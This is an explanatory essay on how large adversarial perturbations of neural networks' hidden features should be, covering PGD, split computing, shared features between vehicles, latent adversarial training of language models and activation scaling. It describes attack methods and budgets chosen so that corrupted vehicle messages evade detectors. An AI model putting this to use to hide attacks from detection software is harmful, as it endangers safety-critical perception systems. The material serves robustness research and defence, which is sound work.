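# How large a perturbation of a neural network's hidden features should be allowed

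## What a perturbation budget is and where hidden features are perturbed

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through a series of layers. The numbers that a middle layer computes are called hidden features, or activations. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the numbers at some point in this series, meant to make the output wrong. Anyone who builds such perturbations, or trains networks to withstand them, has to limit the size of the change. This limit is called the perturbation budget and is usually written ε. Researchers have settled on a few customary values for images, but not for hidden features.

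Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the first adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give a chosen wrong label, without setting a budget for the size of the change. Pixel values had to stay between 0 and 1. They got AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, to label photographs of other things "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on that scale.

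Later work mostly turns the problem round: fix the size of the change, then look for the most harmful change of that size. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) writes it as

max L(F(x + δ), y) over all δ in S,

where F is the network, y the correct label, and L the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. S is the set of permitted perturbations. Everything one assumes about the attacker's strength goes into S.

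In practice S is nearly always a ball, meaning all δ whose size under some norm is at most ε. The l_∞ norm is the largest change in any single coordinate, so an l_∞ budget of 0.03 lets every pixel change by up to 0.03 at once. The l_2 norm is the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes), so an attacker can concentrate an l_2 budget in a few coordinates or spread it over many. Budgets under the two norms can't be compared directly. A perturbation that changes each of d coordinates by ε has an l_2 length of ε√d, and *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) uses this rule to set its l_2 budgets. Its networks played Atari games from four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, so d is 28,224 and √d is 168. An l_∞ budget of 0.001 then corresponds to an l_2 budget of 0.168, which also permits changing one pixel by 0.168 and leaving the rest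 alone.

### Projected gradient descent

The simplest attack within an l_∞ budget takes one step. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, then move every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. They argue that this works because small changes add up across many inputs. If a unit sums n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, the attack shifts the sum by εmn, which grows with n even though the l_∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε.

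Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the same idea in many smaller steps:

1. Pick a random δ inside the permitted set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Move δ by a step of size α in the direction that raises the loss. Under l_∞, this means adding or subtracting α in each coordinate, according to the gradient's sign.
4. If δ has left the permitted set, bring it back to the nearest permitted point. Under l_∞, clip each coordinate to the interval from −ε to ε; under l_2, shrink the whole vector to length ε. With images, also clip x + δ to the valid pixel range.
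5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard tool for attacking networks and for training them on the perturbed images. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they used ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale and seven steps of size 2. Seven steps could move a pixel 14 levels from where it started, so the projection in step 4 is needed to keep it within 8 levels of its original value. Their larger CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

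The number and size of the steps affect how well PGD searches. The budget, by contrast, is an assumption about what the adversary may do, and PGD provides no way to choose it. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* points out that the procedure works for any S. It can therefore be run on hidden features as well as pixels, and with any radius.

An attack's measured success depends a good deal on the budget ε, so a success rate means little without it. The attack success rate, the usual score, is the share of originally correct predictions that an attack makes wrong. Targeted attacks, which steer a model towards a chosen target, have an analogous score. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports a targeted attack on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Its average success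 rate was 4.0% at an l_∞ budget of 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. Increasing the number of search steps from 300 to 500 added only 2.3 points.

### Why pixels had a natural limit

Perturbation budgets for images were originally based on pixel precision and human perception. Digital images often use 8 bits per pixel, so they discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible classifier should not change its answer over differences that small. Mądry and colleagues chose S, the set of allowed perturbations, to capture perceptual similarity between images, and Huang and colleagues likewise describe the size limit as a way to make the change less noticeable to people.

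Both depend on a fixed range that all pixels share. An l_∞ budget applies one constant to every coordinate, as *Feature Squeezing* (2017) observes. This is reasonable when a change of 0.03 means roughly the same thing at every pixel. The range also limits how large a budget can usefully be. An adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture uniformly grey, as Mądry and colleagues remark about an earlier experiment with ε = 0.7, and no classifier could then tell the pictures apart. Knowledge of the pictures can also justify larger budgets. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each pixel is close to either "ink" or "no ink", so Goodfellow and colleagues could use ε = 0.25 and still say that people read the perturbed digits without difficulty.

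The precision argument justifies only changes smaller than one pixel level, and 8/255 is eight levels. The remaining justification is that people cannot see the change, but *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) acknowledges that the budgets now conventional go well past the point where perturbations are imperceptible. *VIP* (2025), on attacks against models that describe images, adds that visibility depends on texture. A flat, uniform patch shows a disturbance that a busy one hides, so a single ε does not suit even all regions of one picture. The 8/255 budget is therefore a convention, though it has a reason behind it, and one can look at the image to check whether the perturbation is visible.

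Even for images, a budget must specify the space in which it applies. Many networks do not take raw pixels; software first subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation σ. If σ is 0.225, a raw budget of 8/255, or 0.031, becomes 0.031 / 0.225, about 0.14, in the network's input. Only the units have changed. Entering 0.031 in the standardised space by mistake allows a raw change of only 0.007, less than two pixel levels, and makes the network look much more robust than it is. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) always defines the budget on raw pixels, then divides both ε and the PGD step size by σ. The valid pixel range needs the same conversion. Early work also used network-specific units. The ε of 0.007 in the best-known picture of Goodfellow and colleagues is the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after one particular network's conversion to real numbers, whereas on a scale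 from 0 to 1 that bit is 0.004.

In data other than images, the units can differ from one coordinate to the next. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) rescales each measurement of network traffic to run from 0 to 1 and applies one l_∞ budget to all of them. At ε = 0.05, a yes-or-no flag may move by 0.05, while a byte count with a range of about 100,000 may move by about 5,000 bytes. People still understand what these measurements mean, so the paper can judge budgets below 0.15 plausible for most of them when an attacker shapes traffic, and treat budgets of 0.30 or more as exploratory upper bounds.

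### Adding the perturbation after the encoder

Now cut a network at one of its middle layers. Call everything up to the cut the encoder g, and everything after it the head f. The hidden features are h = g(x), and the network's output is f(g(x)). A feature-space attack leaves the input x untouched and looks for a δ, of size at most ε, such that

f(g(x) + δ) ≠ y.

PGD works almost the same way on hidden features as on pixels, except that the gradient is taken with respect to h and the result is not clipped to a valid pixel range. Zhang, Abdi and colleagues (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* that hidden features depend on the model and have no explicit bound other than what the computer's number format can hold. Human viewers also don't look at h to judge whether the change was small.

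Another family of attacks also involves hidden features but perturbs the image, so the head receives g(x + δ). *Incorporating Hidden Layer representation into Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2020) describes an image that looks to a person like one picture but has a hidden representation close to that of a picture from another class. Because the attacker changes the pixels, the image budget applies, with its usual justification. One can also perturb the image and limit how far the features may move, which bounds a pixel-space change in feature space. In both cases an actual image produces the features the head receives, whereas adding δ directly to h may give features that no image would produce.

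### What the budget is for

People perturb hidden features for three purposes, and ε does not do the same work in each.

Sometimes a real attacker can reach the features. In split computing, a phone or other small device runs the first layers of a network and a server runs the rest, because the device is too weak for the whole computation and sending the raw input would take too much bandwidth. Zhang and colleagues consider an attacker who alters the features undetected as they cross the wireless link between the two. Features are also exposed in collaborative perception, where vehicles share sensor information so that each can detect objects hidden from its own view. They can exchange raw sensor data, finished bounding boxes, or learned feature maps. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes feature maps as a compromise between bandwidth and accuracy, and rates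 attacks on them as the hardest to carry out, since the altered features have to survive being merged with those of other cars. In *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026), such an attacker aims to hide real objects and create false ones. The attack algorithm in *CP-Guard+* (2025) follows PGD, taking a gradient step on δ and then clipping it to the interval from −Δ to Δ.

A hostile car controls its own transmitter, so it could ignore Δ and send any numbers. *GLST* (2026) keeps the bound "to avoid trivially detectable feature corruption". The budget then serves to hide the attack from detection software rather than from the human eye. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* surveys several defences that compare the feature maps of different cars by distance. On this reading, the correct ε depends on which detector is running and what it lets through, and a ball of convenient radius is at best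 an approximation of that.

In training, by contrast, hidden features can be perturbed even if no attacker could reach them. Szegedy and colleagues tried this in 2013. They generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on them. A small MNIST network trained this way reached a test error below 1.2%, against about 1.3% with dropout, a standard regularisation method. Examples for the higher layers seemed the most useful. Goodfellow and colleagues had less success a year later. When activations had no upper limit, their networks learned to make them very large, so a perturbation of fixed size had little effect. This was an early sign that a budget in hidden features can lose its meaning during training.

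The modern form is latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave well while an adversary perturbs its hidden features within a budget. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), each iteration computes a bounded perturbation δ that raises the loss as much as possible, then trains the model to give the right output from the perturbed features. Ordinary adversarial training perturbs the input instead (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, 2025). Casper, Schulze and colleagues turned to hidden features in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) because nobody can search all the inputs that might trigger a bad behaviour. They used the method to remove trojans (behaviours that someone has planted in a model) without examples of the inputs that trigger them. With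 language models, the adversary may also aim for a particular output. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), it searches for a δ with l_2 length below 6.0 that makes a harmful answer more likely and a harmless one less likely, and training then does the reverse. The limit of 6.0 sets the difficulty of the training and isn't an estimate of what an attacker could do to the model in use, so it should be judged by whether it produces a better model.

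The last purpose is measurement. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) adds normalised random perturbations to a language model's activations, one layer at a time, to find where its safety behaviour fails. For this purpose, ε should allow a fair comparison between layers or between models. Random and adversarial perturbations of the same size can have very different effects. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, and about half were still classified correctly, though people could hardly read them. Adversarial distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

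An attacker's budget is wrong if a detector catches more or less than was assumed in setting it. A training budget can be unhelpful but not wrong, and a probe's budget can make two layers look different when they are not. When the budget ε applies to hidden features instead of pixels, it could keep the value it has for images or be a fraction of the layer's activity. It could also be based on the feature changes that a permitted image change would cause, a fixed amount of damage to the output, or the setting that trained the best model.

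## The case for reusing the image-space budget

The simplest choice is to use the same budget for hidden features as for images. If an attacker may change each pixel of an image by up to 0.01, an attacker on hidden features may change each feature by up to 0.01 as well. Zhang and colleagues do this throughout their study of split computing, though they raise the objection that features have no explicit bound.

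Zhang and colleagues keep l_p limits anyway because such limits give a worst case. The adversary may choose any direction inside an l_p ball, so a server that still recognises the dog after the most harmful perturbation of size 0.01 will also recognise it after radio interference, rounding errors or a clumsier attack of the same size. This holds without a human viewer, so the lack of one in feature space is no objection. Work on cybersecurity and wireless communication already applies l_p limits to data that no person looks at. Zhang and colleagues also claim fairly little for these attacks, calling them an "essential starting point" for testing split networks.

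This is a good argument for using a ball, but it leaves the radius open. The worst case over all changes up to 0.01 matters only if there is already a reason to care about 0.01. For pixels, the reasons were the precision of digital images and the limits of eyesight. Testing several radii reduces the problem, and Zhang and colleagues use values from 0.003 to 0.10. The resulting curve is quite useful for comparing two attacks on the same layer, but much less useful for comparing pixels with features, because nobody has said which pixel radius corresponds to which feature radius.

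Reusing the image-space budget is also practical, which probably explains the habit more than the worst-case argument does. A norm and one number specify the whole budget. Anyone can repeat the experiment without the training data and without deciding which activation statistic to use, which images to compute it over, or whether to set it per feature or for the whole layer. Existing attack code needs little change, and a table can list input attacks and feature attacks side by side under the same ε. The limit also stays the same when someone retrains the model, so two versions of a network can be tested under the same conditions. However, Goodfellow and colleagues had already seen networks learn very large activations, which makes a fixed limit less demanding.

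### What happens at equal ε

The main experiments of Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 photographs that the networks classified correctly before any attack. The photographs come from ImageNet-1K, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Three of the six networks are image classifiers (VGG16, ResNet50 and ResNet152). The other three add a compression layer to these classifiers, which split computing uses to shrink the features before sending them. The attacked features come from the third of five blocks, except in the experiments that vary the depth.

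The perturbations come from ten published attacks. Four use gradients and need full access to the network, three use only its output scores, and three use only the predicted label. Zhang and colleagues did not try gradient attacks that rely on a substitute network, because every model has its own features and the attacker might have to train a great many substitutes.

For the l_∞ attacks, ε has its usual meaning, the maximum change to any element. For the l_2 attacks, it limits the mean squared error, which is the squared length of the perturbation divided by the number of elements. The division is sensible because an image and a compressed feature map can have very different numbers of elements, and a fixed Euclidean length would allow much more change per element in the smaller one. But the same ε allows different amounts of change under the two norms. At ε = 0.01, an l_∞ attack may change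 each element by at most 0.01, whereas an l_2 attack may change them by 0.1 in root mean square. An average over all ten attacks at ε = 0.01 therefore mixes budgets that differ tenfold.

All ten attacks succeeded more often on the input than on the features of ResNet152 with the compression layer at ε = 0.01. The success rate on the input was 57.49% higher on average, though Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they mean percentage points or a ratio. A second comparison, with three of the attacks on all six networks at ε = 0.003, gave a similar average, 58.33%. In the most robust network, a VGG16 variant, feature attacks succeeded 87.8% less often than input attacks.

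Some of this gap comes from the attacks and from the compression layer. Three of the ten attacks search for perturbations in a lower-dimensional space, and these did worst on the features. Their searches were designed for images, and a success rate depends on how well the attack searches as well as how well the network resists. Zhang and colleagues also compared ways of compressing features, with ε raised to 0.05. When the network had a trained compression layer, two of the attacks, Square Attack and Triangle Attack, succeeded 79.07% and 87.22% more often on the input than on the features. When the network used ordinary JPEG compression or rounding instead, the differences fell to 55.8% and 0.25%.

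Zhang and colleagues do not report the range, mean or standard deviation of the activations in any layer they attack. Pixels run from 0 to 1, so a perturbation of 0.01 is a hundredth of their range. In the third block of ResNet152, 0.01 could be a much larger or much smaller fraction of the activation range, and the success rates do not show which.

A smaller experiment on MNIST's handwritten digits shows how much could depend on this. The network has three convolutional layers and classifies 99.42% of clean digits correctly. Zhang and colleagues ran PGD under l_∞ on the pixels and on the output of the second layer, raising ε in ten steps. At ε = 0.05, accuracy was 78.64% under the input attack and 88.63% under the feature attack. At ε = 0.10, accuracy fell to 1.22% under the input attack and 20.58% under the feature attack.

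Accuracy falls very steeply in this range, so a small difference in budget can produce a gap as large as the one in that last pair. Interpolating between the reported values shows that the feature attack at 0.10 does as much damage as an input attack at about 0.076, and the feature attack at 0.05 as much as an input attack at 0.04. From ε = 0.02 upwards, the feature budget has to be 1.2 to 1.35 times the pixel budget to give the same accuracy. So if this network's features were only a third larger than a fair comparison requires, the difference in units would explain the whole MNIST result. The paper doesn't show whether they were.

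### Equal distortion is a different condition

Zhang and colleagues support their case with both theory and experiments. They state in Theorem 2 that, for the same distortion, attacking features is no more effective than attacking the input, and they present the experiments as confirming the theorem.

The theorem uses mutual information. I(A;B) measures how much knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. Let Y be the label, X the image and T the hidden features. The network computes T from X alone, so T cannot hold more information about the label than X does. This is the data processing inequality. Zhang and colleagues take I(Y;T) as their measure of robustness at a layer. They define distortion as the label information that is present in the image but missing from the features, which works out as

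distortion = I(X;Y) − I(Y;T).

An input attack changes the image to X_adv, from which the network computes features T′. A feature attack leaves the image alone and changes the features to T_adv. Assume that the two cause equal distortion:

I(X_adv;Y) − I(Y;T′) = I(X;Y) − I(Y;T_adv).

Rearranging gives

I(Y;T_adv) − I(Y;T′) = I(X;Y) − I(X_adv;Y).

The right-hand side cannot be negative, because the attacker made X_adv from X and so cannot have added information about the label. The features therefore keep at least as much information about the label under the feature attack as under the input attack. Suppose the clean image carries 3 bits about the label, the perturbed image carries 2.8, and each attack causes a distortion of 1 bit. The features then hold 1.8 bits after the input attack and 2 bits after the feature attack. The same proof works for any two successive layers, and Zhang and colleagues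 use it to explain why they found deeper features harder to attack.

The experiments, however, hold ε equal. Distortion in the theorem is an amount of lost information, whereas ε is a distance, and the paper does not connect the two. An equal ε in pixels and features would give equal distortion only by coincidence, because a layer's features can be rescaled without changing the network's output. If an ε of 0.01 disturbs the features less than the pixels, the feature attack causes less distortion and so succeeds less often, a case the theorem does not cover.

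The proof itself raises another difficulty. By the rearranged equation, the features' advantage equals the label information that the attacker destroyed in the image. But Zhang and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper that adversarial perturbations are unobservable and leave the true mutual information unchanged. Under that assumption, X_adv carries as much information about the label as X does, so the right-hand side is zero and the theorem predicts equal robustness at equal distortion.

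The MNIST experiment can be checked against this using its estimates of the label information left in the features. At ε = 0.10, one of the estimators, MINE, gives 1.62 after the feature attack and 1.19 after the input attack. The theorem could account for the difference only if the perturbed digits had lost 0.43 units of label information. If the estimates use natural logarithms, ten equally common digits carry 2.30 units in total, so the loss would be nearly a fifth of the label information in the images. People could still read the digits of Goodfellow and colleagues at a perturbation of 0.25, so digits changed by 0.10 have surely not lost that much. The two attacks therefore probably caused unequal distortion.

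One possible reply from Zhang and colleagues is that "information" should mean what this particular trained network can use, and that an adversarial image has lost plenty of that even though a person can still read it. Some of their text supports this reading, since they describe each trained network as having its own estimate of the mutual information, which an attack can lower. But the proof would then need a different inequality, because the data processing inequality holds for information in the ordinary sense. Usable information can grow from one layer to the next, and early layers are useful because they turn pixels into something a simple classifier can use.

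They could also fairly say that nobody knows how to measure mutual information well in large networks, which is why they measured attack success on ImageNet and used MNIST as a bridge. On MNIST, all five of their estimators show broadly the same trend, with more label information surviving the feature attack. Two of the estimators give upper bounds, and their values near ε = 0.01 are about 10 and 27, far above the maximum for ten classes in any usual unit, so only the trend can count as evidence. But the trend concerns the wrong quantity, because the MNIST experiment also holds ε equal and measures I(Y;T), which is the theorem's conclusion, without checking the premise that the distortions are equal.

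The best reply is probably that the result held across ten attacks, six networks and several budgets, whereas an accident of units should sometimes favour the input. The agreement across networks is some evidence for this, although the six networks are only three designs from two families, each with and without a compression layer. The agreement across attacks adds almost nothing, because ten attacks on one layer of one network all face features of the same size. The experiments do establish that these features were harder to attack at the same numerical ε, and an engineer whose attacker really faces such a limit can use the result as it stands.

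### Fixed limits on features shared between vehicles

Researchers in collaborative perception also put fixed limits on perturbations of hidden features, but they borrow only the l_p ball from image space and choose its size themselves. An early and much-followed example is *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which studies drones that share features computed from images with depth, and self-driving vehicles that share features computed from laser scans (LiDAR). A hostile participant adds δ to the feature map it sends, with an l_∞ limit of 0.1.

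Tu and colleagues concede that such an attacker can send any message. They keep the perturbation small because a small one may be the most dangerous, since it is hard to distinguish from a genuine message. This is a reason to have some limit, but they do not derive 0.1 from it. They also use 0.1 for both the drones and the vehicles, although their networks take different inputs and combine the messages differently.

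At that limit, the attack did far more damage when few vehicles took part. With two vehicles, average precision (a score out of 100 for how well the system finds and places objects) fell from 82.19 to 7.55. With six, it fell from 92.94 to 76.18, because honest messages diluted the hostile one. Random noise drawn evenly from −0.1 to 0.1 had no effect on detection. This control is the closest the paper comes to justifying the limit, since it shows that the network tolerates ordinary disturbances of that size. It does not show whether a detector would miss an adversarial disturbance of that size.

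Tu and colleagues also had evidence that feature values do not carry over between models. They trained a substitute network with the same architecture, data and schedule as the victim's, but perturbations computed on it barely worked, lowering precision with two vehicles only from 82.19 to 81.31. A different random seed can produce different features, and reordering the channels changes the coordinates without losing any information. When they trained the substitute further to make its features resemble the victim's, the attack lowered precision to 72.45. If features differ this much between two copies of one design, a limit of 0.1 may well not mean the same thing in both.

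A fixed limit is also convenient for defence. With one hostile vehicle among four, precision was 52.31 for the ordinary model and 90.00 for a model trained on perturbations within the limit. But Tu and colleagues point out that this kind of training requires knowing the threat in advance.

Later papers kept the form of the budget but changed its size. *MADE* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) follows the attack of Tu and colleagues on two datasets. *CP-Guard+* and *GLST* use other values.

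| Work | Data | Limit on each feature's change | Reason for having a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | Simulated drones and vehicles | 0.1 | The message should be hard to detect |
| Zhao and colleagues | V2X-Sim (simulated) | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 | The altered feature maps look almost normal |
| Zhao and colleagues | DAIR-V2X (real roads) | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | The same |
| *CP-Guard+* | V2X-Sim | 0.10, 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 | The attack should stay stealthy |
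| *GLST* | OPV2V (simulated) | 0.3 | The corruption should not be trivially detectable |

*All Vehicles Can Lie* states the same bound in general form as ‖δ‖ ≤ Δ. The values in the table vary by a factor of forty, from 0.05 to 2.0, although the reason for the bound is nearly always stealth.

The two rows from Zhao and colleagues are the most informative, because the same team ran the same kind of attack on V2X-Sim and DAIR-V2X but used budgets ten to twenty times larger on DAIR-V2X. They do not explain the difference, but their results suggest that an attack on DAIR-V2X needs a larger budget to do similar damage. Without a defence, an attack at 0.1 reduced average precision on V2X-Sim from 61.82 to 36.36, and an attack at 1.5 reduced it on DAIR-V2X from 64.97 to 36.55. The comparison is imperfect because the networks and the numbers of participants also differed. Still, the hostile participant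 in DAIR-V2X is one of only two, which should have made the attack easier, according to the findings of Tu and colleagues. A researcher who had reused the 0.1 budget on DAIR-V2X might have wrongly concluded that the system was robust.

Much of the evidence for stealth consists of pictures. Tu and colleagues plot the feature maps and call the perturbations very subtle. Zhao and colleagues find the artefacts almost imperceptible at both 0.2 and 2.0, and *CP-Guard+* reports that the naked eye can hardly see the difference. These judgements rely on a human viewer, but nobody is watching in this setting. How visible a change is in a plot also depends partly on the range of values the colours cover.

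Software detects these attacks much better than the eye does. The detector of Zhao and colleagues caught 59.3% of hostile participants on V2X-Sim at a limit of 0.05, but 95.8% at 0.1, the value Tu and colleagues had chosen to make messages hard to detect. The detector in *CP-Guard+*, trained on a dataset of such attacks, caught 98.97% of PGD attacks at 0.10 with no false alarms, and all of them at 0.25 and above. These figures make it hard to defend 0.50 or 0.75 as a limit that keeps an attack hidden. They do not show that 0.1 was a poor choice in 2021, because neither detector existed then and both worked on networks other than the original ones.

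The detections can also reveal an attack. In *GLST*, the system reported 0.87 false objects per frame without an attack. PGD within a limit of 0.3 raised this to 29.81, and BIM, a close relative of PGD, raised it to 321.22. A simple test would be enough to notice hundreds of false objects. *All Vehicles Can Lie* compares the objects detected in successive frames and finds an overlap of about 0.8 in normal driving, but rarely above 0.3 under attack.

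In *GLST*, PGD and BIM had the same norm limit, step size and number of steps, and differed only in that PGD started from a random point and BIM from zero. Yet one produced more than ten times as many false objects as the other, so the norm limit did not determine how conspicuous the attack was, even within one network. A third attack, Pretend Benign, tries to mislead the detector while keeping the malicious features similar to benign ones, and concentrates on regions where the receiving car is uncertain. It did less damage than PGD, lowering average precision from 0.91 to 0.37 rather than to 0.04, but it produced only 2.65 false objects per frame.

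## Why one number means different things at different layers

The size of a network's hidden features is partly arbitrary. One can make all the features in a layer ten times larger without changing the network's outputs. A perturbation budget of 0.01 can therefore be strict in one network and generous in another that computes the same function.

### Rescaling a layer

ReLU, a very common activation function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Multiplying its input by a positive number c therefore multiplies its output by c too. Take a network with hidden features h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁) and output W₂h + b₂. Multiply W₁ and b₁ by c, and divide W₂ by c. The features become ch, and the output is

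(W₂/c)(ch) + b₂ = W₂h + b₂,

the same as before, for every input. Now add a perturbation δ to the larger features:

(W₂/c)(ch + δ) + b₂ = W₂(h + δ/c) + b₂.

So a perturbation δ in the rescaled network has the same effect as δ/c in the original, and a budget of ε in the rescaled network is equivalent to a budget of ε/c in the original. This holds under any l_p norm.

Suppose the features are h = (2, 1), the output weights are (1, −1), and the network answers "dog" when the output is positive. The output is 2 − 1 = 1. The most harmful l_∞ perturbation lowers the first feature by ε and raises the second by ε, which reduces the output to 1 − 2ε, so the answer changes at ε = 0.5. Now multiply the features by c = 10 and divide the weights by 10, giving features (20, 10) and weights (0.1, −0.1). The output is still 1, but the same attack reduces it only to 1 − 0.2ε, so the answer changes at ε =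 5. A budget of 1 is enough to change the first network's answer but not the second's, so the second looks safer, even though both networks give the same output for every image. In both networks, the threshold is 0.25 times the largest feature.

Rescaling the features by c does not affect an attack on the pixels, so c can change the result of a comparison between input attacks and feature attacks. If the MNIST network of Zhang and colleagues uses ReLU, dividing the second layer's weights and biases by 1.3 and multiplying the next layer's weights by 1.3 would close most of the gap between the two attacks. A larger factor would make the features look more fragile than the pixels.

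Training often settles on a particular c. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, favours the c that minimises c²‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²/c², which is c² = ‖W₂‖/‖W₁‖ if we ignore the biases. But this only balances the sizes of the two weight matrices and has nothing to do with how large a perturbation the features should withstand.

The strength of the weight decay penalty also affects activation size. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, trained small language models with different amounts of weight decay and found that the peak size of the largest activations varied roughly as λ^(−1/2), where λ is the decay coefficient. Reducing λ tenfold would make them about three times as large. When they continued training from near the peak, the median activation kept growing without weight decay but fell with it, by 11% at a constant learning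 rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. People choose these settings to make training work well, but the settings also change how large a fixed feature budget is relative to the activations.

### The number of features

Layers also differ in width. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model. Between layers, the model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by 2,048 features, which the feed-forward network inside each layer temporarily expands to 8,192. An l_∞ budget of 0.01 permits an l_2 length of up to 0.01 × √2,048 = 0.45 with 2,048 features and 0.91 with 8,192. Conversely, an l_2 budget of 1, spread evenly, changes each of 2,048 features by 0.022 but each of 8,192 features by only 0.011.

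The effect of a perturbation also depends on the weights that follow, so neither norm makes budgets comparable across widths. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that an l_∞ perturbation of size ε can shift a sum of n features with weights of size m by εmn. An l_2 perturbation of the same size can shift it by only εm√n. If m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does under common ways of initialising a network, the l_2 perturbation has the same effect at every width, while the effect of the l_∞ perturbation grows as √n. If the next unit instead averages its inputs, m is 1/n, so the l_∞ perturbation has a constant effect and the effect of the l_2 perturbation shrinks as n grows.

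The gap between the effects of adversarial and random perturbations also grows with width. Uniform random noise between −ε and ε typically shifts the same sum by about εm√(n/3), because most of the changes cancel. At n = 2,048 the adversary's shift is 78 times as large. This probably helps explain why random noise had no effect on the networks of Tu and colleagues at a limit where their attack did great damage. A layer can tolerate random noise of a given size and still be easy to attack.

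In language models, one also has to decide whether the budget applies to each token or to the whole passage. An l_2 budget of 6.0 for each of 4,096 tokens permits a total l_2 norm of 384. The same budget for the whole passage permits 0.094 per token if the attacker spreads it evenly, or 6.0 on one token and nothing on the rest.

### Differences between neurons

A single ε also assumes that a given change has about the same effect for every feature in the layer. Xu, Tao and Zhang (2020) reject this assumption in *D²B* and call a uniform bound on internal values "meaningless". They report that a small change in some neurons' activations can alter the classification substantially, while a change orders of magnitude larger in others does very little.

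Their attack perturbs the image but limits how far the internal values may move. Their first, simple version let each neuron move by a fixed percentage of the range it covers on the training images. With a 10% limit, a neuron that ranges from 0 to 1,000 and is currently at 500 could move between 400 and 600. With a 2% limit, on a ResNet152 trained to resist attacks, this version produced an unnatural-looking image and a less confident wrong answer than their final method did. Their point about sensitivity also applies to changing features directly, although the unnatural-looking image is only evidence about changing images.

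Xu and colleagues add that even for one neuron, the same change can mean different things depending on the starting value. In a distribution they plot, moving by 0.5 from 1 passes the values of a large share of the training images, while the same move from 4 passes hardly any because 4 is already in the tail. They therefore use a quantile budget, which limits the share of its own distribution that each value may move past.

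The effect of a perturbation also depends on whether it is added before or after the ReLU. Adding 3 to a value of −5 before the ReLU has no effect, since −5 and −2 both become 0, but adding 3 after the ReLU turns that 0 into 3. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so an attacker who perturbs the features after it can reproduce anything that the same l_∞ or l_2 budget allows before it, and can usually do more.

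The rescaling argument also works on single neurons. Suppose we multiply only the second feature in the example by 10 and divide its output weight by 10. The features are now (2, 10), the weights are (1, −0.1), and the output is still 1. An l_∞ attack of size ε reduces the output to 1 − 1.1ε, so the threshold is 0.91. This is 0.09 of the largest feature, down from 0.25. Dividing by the size of the largest feature therefore corrects for rescaling the whole layer equally, but not for rescaling its neurons by different amounts.

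### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a handful of activations thousands of times larger than the rest. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In the examples they plot for LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 activations are massive.

| Model | Largest | Top 1% | Top 10% | Median | A change of 0.1 as a share of the largest / the median |
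|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.004% / 50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.008% / 25% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.001% / 33% |

The first five columns, from Sun and colleagues, show why scaling the budget to the largest feature works poorly here, though it worked well in the two-feature example. One per cent of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B is 26, or 131 times the median. A budget of that size would let an attacker replace nearly everything in the layer.

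Massive activations matter a great deal to the model, but they vary little relative to their size. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, the model's average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and its ability to predict ordinary text collapsed. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. Setting the massive ones to their average values did almost no harm, so the model seems to use them as constants. The largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, whereas an activation at the median averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3. A change of 0.3 is therefore one standard deviation for the median activation but only about a five-hundredth of a standard deviation for the largest. An absolute budget would count that change equally for both, while a whitened budget, which divides each feature's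 change by its standard deviation, would count it as far larger for the median activation.

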